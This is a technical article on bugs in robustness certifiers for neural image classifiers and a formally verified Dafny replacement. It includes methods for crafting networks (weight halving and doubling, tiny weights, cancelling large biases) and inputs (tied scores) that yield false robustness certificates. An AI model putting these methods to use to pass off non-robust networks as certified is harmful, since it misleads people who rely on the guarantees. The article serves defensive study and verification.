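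Tobler and colleagues describe a toy network that multiplies its single input x by 0.00001 and then outputs the result and its negative. It predicts class 1 when x is 0 or more and class 2 when x is negative. The first layer's norm is 0.00001, so one step of power iteration turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ should restore the length to 1, but the program divides by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and gets a length of 0.09. After another step the length is 0.009, and it keeps shrinking.

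The length of v cancels out in the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, so this would not affect the ratio unless the program protects that division in the same way. The program estimates the norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. The second layer doubles this, so the program reports L as 1.887 × 10⁻⁵ when it should be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This is enough to produce a false certificate. At x = 1, the margin is 2 × 10⁻⁵. For ε = 1.05, the program certifies the output because the margin exceeds 1.05 × 1.887 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 1.98 × 10⁻⁵. But the network assigns the input −0.04, which is only 1.04 away, to class 2.

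In a realistic network the error can be far larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to an accuracy of 98.45%, with no attempt to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubled every weight in the last. Since R(x/2) = R(x)/2, the two changes cancel, so the network's behavior and its true Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. But the program's estimate for the shrunken layer eventually falls much faster than the weights do, and the doubling in the last layer no longer makes up for it.

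The program then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, which would mean that almost every correct prediction was robust. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples, inputs within that distance that change the prediction, for 8,682 of the test images the program had certified, or 87% of the full test set of 10,000. Someone who knew that Leino and colleagues had reached only 62.8% at this ε might suspect the higher figure, but an attacker could probably get a more believable one by stopping the halving earlier.

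An attacker could publish a network online and falsely advertise it as robust, and anyone who checked the claim with this certifier would seem to confirm it. According to Tobler and colleagues, the attacker may only need to choose the initial weights, because the fault can persist through robust training. In their toy case, training left the weights unchanged.

An accuracy test would not reveal the fault, because the altered network makes the same predictions as the original. Verified robust accuracy would not reveal it either, because the faulty program computes it. Attacking the certified outputs does reveal it, but only on a network with a layer of very small weights, which a tester would have little reason to build. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with a smaller number would only force the attacker to use smaller weights. Checking whether the length is 0 before dividing is safer.

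### Weights too small for the arithmetic

Rounding can reduce the computed constant to 0. Tobler and colleagues show this with a network that has two weights, t and −t. The value of t is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can store with full accuracy. For an input x, the network's scores are tx and −tx, so it predicts class 1 when x is positive and class 2 when x is negative.

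The margin Lipschitz constant is 2t, about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the program computes 0, probably because it squares a vector's entries to find its length. The square of 2t is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, far below the smallest positive number single precision can represent, so it becomes 0.

With L = 0, the program checks only whether the margin is greater than 0, whatever the value of ε. At x = 1 the margin is 2t, so the program certifies the output even for ε = 1,000, although x = −1 already gives the other class. Training did not repair the network in the experiment. The training inputs were also tiny, so both scores rounded to 0 and 100 rounds of training did not change the weights.

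An attacker can exploit this with the same halving and doubling as before, so correcting only the added 10⁻⁹ would not stop the attack. Tests with normal-sized weights would never reach the range where the squares vanish. The replacement certifier by Tobler and colleagues avoids the problem by calculating with exact fractions.

### Tied scores

The remaining fault is in the check itself, so it occurs even when every Lipschitz constant is correct. To compute the score of ⊥, the program has to find the largest value of N(v)[i] + εLᵢⱼ among all classes except the predicted class j. To exclude j, it replaces entries with minus infinity before taking the maximum, but it replaces every entry whose original score equals the top score, not just the entry at position j. If another class has the same score as j, the program leaves that class out too, although it is the closest competitor.

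Consider a network that outputs 0.9x and −0.9x, so that L is 1.8. On the input 0, the scores are [0, 0], and the usual rule for ties selects class 1. The score of ⊥ should be 0 + 1.8ε, which is positive for any positive ε, so the network should give no prediction. But the program replaces both entries with minus infinity before taking their maximum, so the score of ⊥ is minus infinity. Class 1 then beats ⊥, and the program certifies the output for every ε. This is wrong because the input lies on the boundary between the classes, and any negative input, however close to 0, gives class 2.

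The fault also occurs when only the top scores are tied. With scores [5, 5, 1], the program ignores the second class and compares the first only with the third. It certifies the output whenever 5 is greater than 1 + εL, even though the slightest change could switch the prediction to the second class.

Here the attacker only has to know the network's weights and choose its input, and needs no influence over the network itself. Tobler and colleagues searched for inputs with gradient descent, adjusting each one step by step to bring all its scores to 0. For networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, they found inputs that the program would certify at any ε. These networks had no constant terms, so an all-zero input, such as a black image, gives a score of 0 for every class without any search.

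Ordinary test images almost never produce an exact tie for the top score, so even a large test set may not include one. A tester would have to think of ties beforehand, just as the tester of the maximum routine in the first section would have had to think of negative numbers.

### The developers' response

Tobler and colleagues told the developers about the two coding mistakes, one in the rescaling and one in the treatment of ties, but mention no reply in their paper. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson offer version 1.1.1 of the software on *gloro*, its Python Package Index page. They do not warn about either mistake there, but they do tell users to make power iteration converge before certifying anything. The release notes in Safety CLI's *Gloro* list no fix to the soundness of the certificates. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, dates the last change to the source repository to 7 August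 2025, after the paper appeared, but does not describe the change. The developers may therefore have corrected the source code without releasing a new package.

Tobler and colleagues still consider the program good enough for training, where a wrong constant does not by itself produce a false guarantee. For safety-critical or security-critical networks, they recommend certifying the outputs with a separate program that has been proved correct.

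## A robustness certifier proved correct in Dafny

Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote their replacement certifier in Dafny and presented it at the 2025 conference on Computer Aided Verification. The certifier applies the same margin check as the program by Leino and colleagues, but it uses exact fractions and overestimates any constant it has to approximate. Dafny has checked a proof that the program returns "certified" only if the output is robust. The software has been public under an open licence since April 2025, as *Artifact accompanying the paper "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks"*.

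### Why they verified a simple tool

Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it, so it helps to keep the program small. A network verifier reasons symbolically about the network, and this gets harder as the network grows. They instead used certifying computation, which leaves a complicated program unverified and proves the correctness of a small one that checks its results.

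The complicated program here is the training algorithm. The networks were trained with the method of Leino and colleagues, including its power iteration. The certifier uses none of the constants that training computes. It takes only the finished matrices, without the extra class ⊥, and computes its own constants from them. If training goes wrong, the certifier will therefore certify fewer outputs, but it will not issue false certificates.

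However, the certifier is less precise than a verifier, which can examine the region around a particular input. The certifier uses the same constant for each pair of classes on every input, so it is useful only for networks trained to keep these constants small.

### The specification

The certifier first computes the margin Lipschitz constants, once per network. After that it receives one vector of scores at a time and decides whether to certify it. For a network N, a score vector y and a perturbation bound ε, the answer "certified" has to imply that

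for all v: N(v) = y ⟹ (for all u: ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ArgMax(N(u)) = ArgMax(y)).

This means that if an input v produced these scores, every input within ε of v gets the same class as v. The statement has to cover every such v because the certifier is not given the input.

The specification also needs a definition of the operator norm, on which the constants depend. In Dafny, Tobler and colleagues define ‖M‖ₒₚ as the smallest number c ≥ 0 for which ‖Mv‖ ≤ c‖v‖ for every vector v. They declare it as a *ghost* function, which proofs can refer to but the compiler leaves out, because no program could calculate the norm from this definition by trying infinitely many vectors. The running program instead computes an upper bound, which is proved never to be smaller than the norm.

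### Gram iteration

That number comes from Gram iteration, a method that Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. Power iteration multiplies a vector by the matrix again and again, while Gram iteration multiplies the matrix by itself. It starts with A₀ = M and repeatedly computes

Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ.

After k steps, it computes the *Frobenius norm* of Aₖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and then takes the square root of that norm k times.

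The result can never be too low, for two reasons. Write F(M) for the Frobenius norm.

- The operator norm is at most F(M). Each entry of Mv is the dot product of a row of M with v, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the length of the row times ‖v‖. Squaring these limits and adding them up over all rows gives ‖Mv‖² ≤ F(M)²‖v‖².
- The operator norm of MᵀM is the square of the operator norm of M. Soundness needs only that it is no smaller than the square. This holds because ‖Mv‖² equals the dot product of v and MᵀMv, which is at most ‖v‖ · ‖MᵀM‖ₒₚ‖v‖.

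So F(A₁) is an upper limit on ‖M‖ₒₚ², and its square root is an upper limit on ‖M‖ₒₚ. The same argument applies to each further step. The limit also gets closer to the true norm, because squaring makes the largest stretch dominate the others. For the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal, whose norm is 3, the calculation goes as follows:

| Steps | Diagonal of Aₖ | F(Aₖ) | Upper limit on the norm of M |
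|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 3.162 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 9, 1 | 9.055 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 81, 1 | 81.006 | 3.00006 |

Power iteration approached the same norm from below.

Delattre and colleagues prove that the limit is valid at every step and that it converges superlinearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a larger factor each time. In their experiment, Gram iteration converged to machine precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each step of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

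The difference matters most for matrices on which power iteration stalls. One example is the diagonal matrix with 65,536 rows from the previous section, where power iteration stopped at 0.9 instead of the correct value, 1. Gram iteration starts at 230 on this matrix and falls to 1.07 after five steps and 1.0007 after six. Stopping Gram iteration too early loses some valid certificates but produces no false ones.

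The steps are still necessary in practice. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that, for the networks he tested, the Frobenius norm and a similar ready-made formula overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Across all the layers, these overestimates multiply to a factor between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, so no output would pass the check.

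### Keeping the numbers short

In exact arithmetic, multiplying two fractions roughly doubles the number of digits, so after a dozen steps the entries would be thousands of digits long. After each multiplication, the certifier therefore divides the matrix by r, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, and cuts every entry to 16 decimal places.

Both operations change the matrix, so the program records each change. It saves r to multiply back in later. For the cut, it computes the matrix E of what it removed and saves an upper bound e on the Frobenius norm of E. By Weyl's inequality, the norm before the cut is at most the norm after it plus e. For a 784 × 784 matrix, the size that MNIST images require, e is at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

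At the end, the program goes back through its records from the last step to the first. If b is an upper limit on the norm after a step, then

√(r · (b + e))

is an upper limit on the norm before it. In the example with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, two steps give r = 9.0554 and then r = 0.98788. The last matrix has Frobenius norm 1, because the program has just divided it by its own norm. Going backwards, √0.98788 is 0.99392, and √(9.0554 × 0.99392) is 3.00006, the same as in the table.

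Most of the running time goes into computing MᵀM, so Tobler and colleagues wrote a faster routine for it. The routine stores M transposed and computes only half the entries of the product, copying the rest because the product is symmetric. These shortcuts make it easy to mix up two indices. The specification therefore uses the textbook definition of the product, and Dafny has checked that the fast routine always gives the same matrix.

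### Square roots from above

The square root of a fraction is usually not a fraction, so the program has to approximate it, and again the approximation must not be too low. It uses Heron's method, which dates from antiquity. To find the square root of x, it starts with r = x, or with r = 1 if x is below 1, and repeatedly replaces r with

(r + x/r) / 2.

For x = 10, this gives 10, 5.5, 3.659, 3.196 and 3.1625, and the true root is about 3.1623.

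The loop invariant is r ≥ √x. It holds at the start because x ≥ √x when x ≥ 1, and 1 ≥ √x when x < 1. Each pass preserves it because the new value is the average of r and x/r, and the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, which here is x.

The loop can therefore stop at any time and still return a safe value. It stops when a pass lowers r by no more than 10⁻¹¹. If that has not happened after two million passes, it stops anyway and prints a warning.

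### Building the margin bound

With an upper limit on the norm of each matrix, the program can calculate the margin Lipschitz constant for a pair of classes i and j. The routine looks like this in simplified form:

```
method MarginBound(N, norms, i, j) returns (r)
  requires  norms[k] is at least the operator norm of matrix k, for every k
  ensures   r is a margin Lipschitz constant of N for classes i and j
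{
  k := last layer;
  r := upper limit on the length of (row j − row i) of matrix k;
  while k > first layer
    invariant  r is a margin Lipschitz constant for layers k to last
  {
    k := k − 1;
    r := norms[k] × r;
  }
}
```

The calculation runs from the last layer to the first. The invariant is that r is a valid constant for the network formed by the layers covered so far. When the loop stops, those layers are the whole network, so the invariant is then the same as the postcondition.

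Dafny could not find the proof unaided, so Tobler and colleagues supplied three lemmas. The first is that the length of a vector is an upper bound on the operator norm of the one-row matrix containing that vector. The second is that an upper bound on the norm of the row difference is a margin Lipschitz constant for a one-layer network. Together they imply that the invariant holds before the loop begins. The third is that if r is valid for some layers, multiplying r by the norm of the layer in front of them gives a valid constant with that layer included, so each pass preserves the invariant.

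In the two-input network from the first section, r starts at 1.41, which covers only the second layer, and one pass raises it to 2.83, which covers both layers.

Dafny rejects any call to this routine unless it can prove the precondition that the supplied norms are large enough. The postcondition of Gram iteration guarantees that they are.

### The final check

The margin check from the previous section takes only a few lines:

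```
method Certify(y, ε, L) returns (answer)
  ensures  if answer is yes, then for every network N and input v
           such that N(v) = y and L holds valid constants for N,
           the output is robust at ε
{
  j := ArgMax(y);
  for each class i other than j {
    if y[j] − y[i] ≤ ε × L[i][j] { return no; }
  }
  return yes;
}
```

The method receives only the scores and the constants, so its postcondition does not refer to a particular network, and the guarantee holds for any network that fits those values. The proof about the constants connects this guarantee to the real network.

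### How the proof blocks the earlier faults

Tobler and colleagues demonstrate the four faults in the earlier program with small networks and attacks built to trigger them, and they present the faults as a reason to verify such programs. The proof excludes these faults even if the researchers never encountered them while writing it, because each fault would make one of the conditions above false and Dafny would then reject the program.

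Power iteration estimates the norm from below, so it fails the norm routine's postcondition, which requires the result to be at least ‖M‖ₒₚ. Tobler and colleagues add that the method may not converge if the random start vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

The same postcondition rules out the faulty rescaling, in which the program added 10⁻⁹ to a length before dividing by it. The verified code divides by 1 if the matrix is all zeros. Otherwise it divides by r and later multiplies by the same r. Adding 10⁻⁹ to r would be harmless if the code also multiplied by the enlarged number. If it multiplied by a smaller number than it divided by, the result could fall below the norm and the proof would fail. On the toy network that exposed this fault, a safe constant must be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the verified certifier computes about 2.002 × 10⁻⁵.

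For weights so small that their squares can round to 0, the computed length of the row difference must not be below the true length. Dafny's type for real numbers compiles to exact fractions, so nothing rounds to 0. In the network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the true constant is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸ and the certifier computes 7.28 × 10⁻¹². The difference comes from the stopping rule for square roots. Heron's method starts at 1 and, when the number is this small, roughly halves its estimate r on each pass. The 37th pass lowers r by less than 10⁻¹¹, so the loop stops. The resulting constant is safe but more than 10²⁶ times too high, so the certifier will refuse nearly all of this network's outputs.

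Certifying tied scores would violate the postcondition of the final check. The verified loop skips the predicted class by position, not by score, so it still compares the predicted class with any class tied with it. The lead over that class is 0, which is not greater than ε times the constant, so the certifier refuses. It refuses the scores [0, 0], for example, even at ε = 0.

### Results on three datasets

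Tobler and colleagues trained one network for each of three image datasets and ran the certifier on all 10,000 test images of each, using a 2021 laptop. The last two rows of the table compare the results with those of Leino and colleagues' unverified program on the same networks.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Gram iteration steps | 11 | 12 | 12 |
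| Time to compute the constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified robust | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Verified robust accuracy | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Certified robust, points below the unverified program | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Verified robust accuracy, points below the unverified program | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The verified certifier therefore accepts almost as many images as the unverified program, with 2 fewer out of 10,000 on MNIST and 30 fewer on CIFAR-10. These small gaps also suggest that the flaw in power iteration mattered little for these networks. The exact constants lie between the power iteration and Gram iteration estimates, so, rounding aside, using them would have removed at most 30 of the unverified program's certificates on any of the three test sets. However, these were ordinary networks and images, not cases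 an attacker would choose.

Tobler and colleagues attacked the MNIST images with several standard methods to see how many robust outputs the certifier misses. The attacks changed the prediction for about 2.5% of the images, so at most about 97.5% of the outputs are robust at ε = 0.3. The share that the certifier accepts is 1.72 percentage points below that limit.

Each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of network size. Tobler and colleagues cite median times between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds for other methods on comparable networks. With ten classes, the check needs fewer than 50 comparisons and 10 arithmetic operations of each kind, so most of that time is probably spent reading the scores and printing the answer.

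Computing the constants takes most of the time, and how long it takes depends heavily on the size of the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and an MNIST image of 784, about a quarter as many. The work of multiplying two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, so CIFAR-10 requires about 60 times as much work as MNIST. This accounts for most of the difference between 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. The user waits only once per network, but a team that retrains its network every day could not use the certifier.

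Murray later reduced the time for the CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds. His version multiplies the matrices in double-precision floating point, adds a proven bound on the rounding error, and computes MMᵀ instead of MᵀM when that matrix is smaller. For each layer of the three networks, the results agree with the exact calculation to within 4 parts in 10¹¹. He proved the method correct in Rocq but did not verify the Python program that implements it, so users of the faster version lose the proof about the code.

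On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Tobler and colleagues' verified robust accuracy is only 0.3 points below the best unverified result they found, which is 95.7%. On Fashion MNIST, their result is 6 points above the best earlier one they know of. On CIFAR-10, the best unverified result is 78.1%, more than twice their 35.95%, and it comes from a more advanced kind of network. They suggest that plain networks like theirs may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10. If so, few people would deploy the type of network their certifier supports for that task.

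### Sound without being useful

As the first section noted, a certifier that refuses every output also satisfies a specification of this kind. Murray calls such a certifier *vacuous*.

Tobler and colleagues could not also require the program to certify every robust output, because their method is too imprecise, as the two-input network shows. A tool that met both requirements would have to be a complete verifier, with the computation that involves. The evidence that the certifier is useful therefore comes from the table above.

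For the same reason, a refusal gives little information about whether an output is robust. On CIFAR-10, the certifier refuses 53.9% of the test images. Murray attacked the same network and found changes within ε that alter the prediction for 33.4% of all the test images, so refusal was the only correct answer for these. For the remaining 20.5% of images refused, either a stronger attack would succeed, or the output is robust and the certifier's constants are too high to show it. Murray thinks the size of this group suggests that the constants are loose for CIFAR-10.

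### Robust but wrong

The specification does not mention the correct class either, so a certified prediction may be wrong.

On CIFAR-10, the certifier accepts 46.12% of the test images, but the network classifies only 35.95% both robustly and correctly. The remaining 10.17%, about 1,000 images, have valid certificates but are misclassified. More than one certificate in five belongs to a misclassified image, compared with about one in twenty on Fashion MNIST and one in 280 on MNIST.

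No improvement to the proof could remove these cases, because nobody has a formal definition of which pixel patterns show a cat. The test set has labels for 10,000 images, and verified robust accuracy is the share of these images for which the output is both correct and certified robust. These outputs stay correct under every permitted change, so this figure is also a lower limit on the network's accuracy under attack on the test images. In operation there are no labels, so the user of a certificate learns only that the prediction is stable.

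### What the proof assumes

The Dafny proof assumes several facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration, that the operator norm is at most the Frobenius norm and that the norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M. The definition of the operator norm, as printed in the paper, lists its properties without constructing it, so the proof also assumes that a number with those properties exists.

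All of these are textbook mathematics, and the two facts about norms follow from the short arguments above. The greater risk is that someone writes an axiom down incorrectly. If a formal version left out a condition, such as that two vectors must have the same length, it could be false in some unusual case. A false axiom can make it possible to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Proving the facts instead of assuming them would remove this risk but would take more work.

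The specification also covers only the plain ReLU networks described in the first section, which have no constant terms, or *biases*. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add. A bias shifts the outputs for two inputs equally, so the distance between those outputs and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. Only the definition of the network and the proofs that use it would need to change. Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers contain, would take more work, though Delattre and colleagues designed Gram iteration with these layers in mind.

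The proof does not cover the code that reads the weights and scores from text and passes them to the verified methods. If that code misread a weight, the certifier would compute correct constants for the wrong network, and its certificates would not apply to the real one. Users also have to trust Dafny's compiler and solver.

The specification applies to a vector y that equals N(v) exactly in real arithmetic, but the certifier receives its scores from a network that computes in floating point. Tobler and colleagues identify this gap as important future work, and Murray has since used it to obtain false certificates from their certifier.

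## False certificates from a formally verified certifier

Murray, one of the developers of the Dafny certifier, later found inputs for which it issues false certificates. The certificates are false because the specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, while a deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation. The program still meets that specification, and Dafny's proof still holds.

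Here N is the network in real arithmetic, and N̂ is the same network as a computer runs it. The certifier receives the scores N̂(x), which usually differ slightly from N(x). When they differ, the certifier's theorem does not apply to x, because it assumes exact scores. Even if the scores agreed at x, the theorem would only describe the classes that N assigns to nearby inputs, while the user gets the classes that N̂ assigns.

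Jia and Rinard had already used rounding errors to get false answers from a complete verifier, by looking for images that are only just robust. This approach was less certain to work on a Lipschitz-based certifier, because its constants overestimate how much a network's output can change, and the overestimate might have been large enough to absorb any rounding errors.

### Looking for counterexamples

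Murray tested this on the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Tobler and colleagues had used. He ran them in single precision, rounding each multiplication and addition to the nearest representable number, as the IEEE 754 floating-point standard prescribes. A counterexample was a pair of inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart, for which the certifier certified the output on x but the running network put x′ in a different class. He rechecked every pair with exact fractions.

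His first search looked for counterexamples at any ε, however small. It started from a test image and used the DeepFool attack to find a nearby input in another class. It then repeatedly halved the line between the two points until it had a pair so close to the boundary between the classes that rounding determined the outcome. Finally, it moved x away from the boundary as long as the certifier still certified x at its growing distance from x′.

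This search succeeded on all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 counterexamples for each. In single precision, which has 24 binary digits, their ε values ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The range was about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in half precision, which has 11 binary digits, and about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. So the certifier is unsound for deployed networks, although the single-precision counterexamples occur at ε values far below any change that matters in practice.

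The second search was closer to how people would use the certifier. It required x to be an unaltered test image and used the standard ε for each dataset (0.3, 0.25 or 0.141). The other input also had to be a valid 8-bit image, with every pixel value at one of 256 levels. For each certified test image, an attack tried five times, with 200 steps per try, to find such an input that the network classified differently from x. It found none for any of the three networks.

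Murray explains this by comparing the rounding errors with the slack in the check. A certificate can be false only if the rounding errors in the margins for x and x′ together exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which εL overestimates the real loss of margin. In these networks the rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed by a large amount. The certificates therefore appear to be reliable in practice, but this depends on a property of the network that the certifier never checks.

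### Biases that cancel

In his third experiment, Murray took the role of an attacker who supplies the network and can make its rounding errors large. He added a huge constant B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and removed its effect in the output layer. If h is the vector that the last hidden layer originally produced and M is the output matrix, the new scores are

M(h + b) − Mb = Mh,

where b is the vector with B in every position. In real arithmetic the constant cancels. The one difference is that the hidden neurons are now always positive, so ReLU no longer sets any of them to 0, which changes the scores slightly.

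The certifier's check stays essentially the same, since biases do not change the Lipschitz constants and the margins barely move.

In single precision, however, the cancellation is inexact. Near a million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. The output layer then multiplies these large numbers by its weights and adds up the products, which introduces further rounding errors in proportion to the size of the products. Subtracting the second bias removes the million but leaves the errors, which are large compared with the scores. Murray found that this increased the difference between the real and the computed outputs by a factor of about a million.

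He then repeated the second search on the altered networks:

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant B | 1 million | 3 million | 4 million |
| Test images with a false certificate | 24 | 204 | 370 |
| Share of certified images | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

These are ordinary test images at the standard ε. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of its 10,000 outputs. The other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

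The attack produces far fewer false certificates than the 8,682 that came from halving and doubling weights with the unverified certifier. But the earlier attack relied on a coding mistake, and this one works on a program that has none. A bias of a million is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues spread a much larger number across a chain of ordinary-looking weights.

The Dafny proof covers only networks without biases, so it does not apply to the altered networks. Extending it to biases would not stop the attack, however, because the theorem about real arithmetic also holds for these networks. The counterexamples at tiny ε did not need biases.

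### Allowing for rounding

No Lipschitz constant is large enough to fix the problem, because a network that rounds is not a Lipschitz function. If a function rounds its input to the nearest whole number, the inputs 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 but their outputs differ by 1, which is 500 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides.

Murray therefore keeps the constant for the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. This bound has to hold for every input within ε of x, because any of them could change class.

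The calculation starts from the rounding error of a single operation. In single precision, a result differs from the exact one by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, apart from a tiny extra error for numbers very close to 0. When a computer adds up n products, these errors can accumulate to at most a fraction

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

of the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, γₙ is about 0.00005.

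The certifier then goes through the network layer by layer and keeps two numbers. The first, rₖ, is an upper limit on the length of the exact vector after layer k. The second, Dₖ, is an upper limit on the distance between that vector and the one the computer produces. At the input, r₀ is ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ is 0, because the network receives its input exactly. For a layer with matrix M, bias b and n inputs, followed by ReLU, the rules are

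rₖ = ‖M‖ₒₚ rₖ₋₁ + ‖b‖

Dₖ = (‖M‖ₒₚ + κ‖|M|‖ₒₚ) Dₖ₋₁ + κ‖|M|‖ₒₚ rₖ₋₁ + u‖b‖,

leaving out the tiny error for numbers near 0. Here |M| is the matrix M with all minus signs removed, and κ, which is slightly more than (n + 1)u, combines the errors from the matrix product and from adding the bias. The first part of the rule for Dₖ covers the deviation that the layer receives and stretches. The rest is the new error that the layer adds, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles.

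From the last of these values, the certifier works out how far rounding can move the margin between two classes. It does this twice, giving E₀ for x itself and E₁ for any input within ε of x. It certifies the output if, for every class i other than the predicted class j,

N̂(x)[j] − N̂(x)[i] > εLᵢⱼ + E₀ + E₁.

The proof goes from x to a nearby input x′ in three steps. The computed margin at x is within E₀ of the exact margin there. The exact margin at x′ is at most εLᵢⱼ smaller than at x. The computed margin at x′ is within E₁ of the exact margin there. If the inequality holds, the computed margin at x′ is still positive and the class stays the same.

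The two-input network from the first section has a margin of 2 on the input (3, 1), and its L is 2.83. In single precision, E₀ + E₁ is about 0.000007, so the largest ε that the certifier accepts drops by only 0.0000025. Adding a million to both hidden neurons and cancelling it in the output layer raises E₀ + E₁ to about 1.2, so the certifier has to refuse many more outputs.

These error limits are valid only if no number in the calculation *overflows*, meaning that it becomes too large for the format to represent. The certifier therefore also checks that no product or sum in any layer can exceed the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For layer k, this check uses the maximum length of the computed input vector, which is rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁. So the certifier checks the first layer for overflow, calculates D₁, uses D₁ to check the second layer, and so on.

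Murray ran the new certifier on all the counterexamples from his searches, and it refused to certify any of them. On the networks with large biases, it refused to certify any output at the standard ε. An attacker can no longer get false certificates in this way, but a user who receives such a network gets no certificates.

### What the allowance costs

A stricter check certifies fewer outputs. Besides the three image networks, Murray tested one network on HIGGS, a particle-physics task with 28 measurements per example, and two on EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision.

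| Network | No allowance for rounding | Worst-case allowance | Allowance from measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is small for most of the networks, but on CIFAR-10 more than half of the certificates are lost. The difference comes from the length of the input vector relative to ε, not from the size of the network, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the other part of the check, εL, grows with ε. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as its ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10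 is slightly larger than εL, so the check requires about twice as much margin as before.

The worst-case allowance is usually much larger than the actual rounding error, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as far as it can. Before deployment, developers can reduce the allowance by also running the network in double precision and comparing the two runs just before the output layer. The distance between the two vectors, plus the small worst-case error of the double-precision run, is an upper bound on the rounding error at x. This bound replaces the estimate behind E₀.

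They cannot measure E₁ in the same way, because it covers infinitely many inputs. But the double-precision run also gives the actual length of the vector after each layer. Adding the measurement error and ε times the Lipschitz constant of the layers so far to this length gives an upper limit on the length for all inputs within ε of x, which is often much lower than rₖ. On CIFAR-10, the two measurements recover about half of the lost certificates, raising verified robust accuracy from 16.96% to 27.52%, compared with 35.95% without any allowance. On HIGGS, they recover about four-fifths of the loss.

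In double precision, the allowance is so small that the certifier accepts exactly the same outputs as in real arithmetic, but in half precision it accepts none. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, γₙ is about 3.5 in half precision, so the possible error is larger than the numbers themselves. This rules out many of the fast, low-precision formats in which people run large networks.

Other verifiers that allow for the network's rounding lose more verified accuracy by doing so. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, whose GPUPoly component runs on graphics processors. GPUPoly's single-precision mode achieved a verified robust accuracy of 90.46% on MNIST but at most 0.02% on the other four image networks. Even after he changed it to use double precision internally and to undercount the network's rounding errors, it reached only 17.49% on Fashion MNIST,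 where his own certifier reached 79.08%. ERAN's task was also easier, because its regions of permitted changes lay inside his. The main difference is that GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers, while Murray subtracts a single amount from the final margin.

### A proved method in an unproved program

Murray proved the repaired method in Rocq, including the error limits, the overflow check and the final theorem. But the repair introduces a different gap, because the certifier that people run is a separate, unverified program of about 2,000 lines of Python. He used AI tools to write both the proofs and the program, and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself.

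There is some evidence that the program is correct. Its real-arithmetic part gives exactly the same results as the verified Dafny certifier on the three image networks. There is no verified program to compare the rounding allowance with, so Murray relied on a careful audit and on the counterexamples.

Passing ordinary tests would be weak evidence that this part of the code is correct. The second search found no false certificate from the Dafny certifier on the original networks, even though that certifier makes no allowance for rounding in the network. A Python program with a mistake in its allowance would probably pass the same test. The altered networks are a harder test, but the certifier certifies none of their outputs, so an allowance that is somewhat too small might pass that test too.

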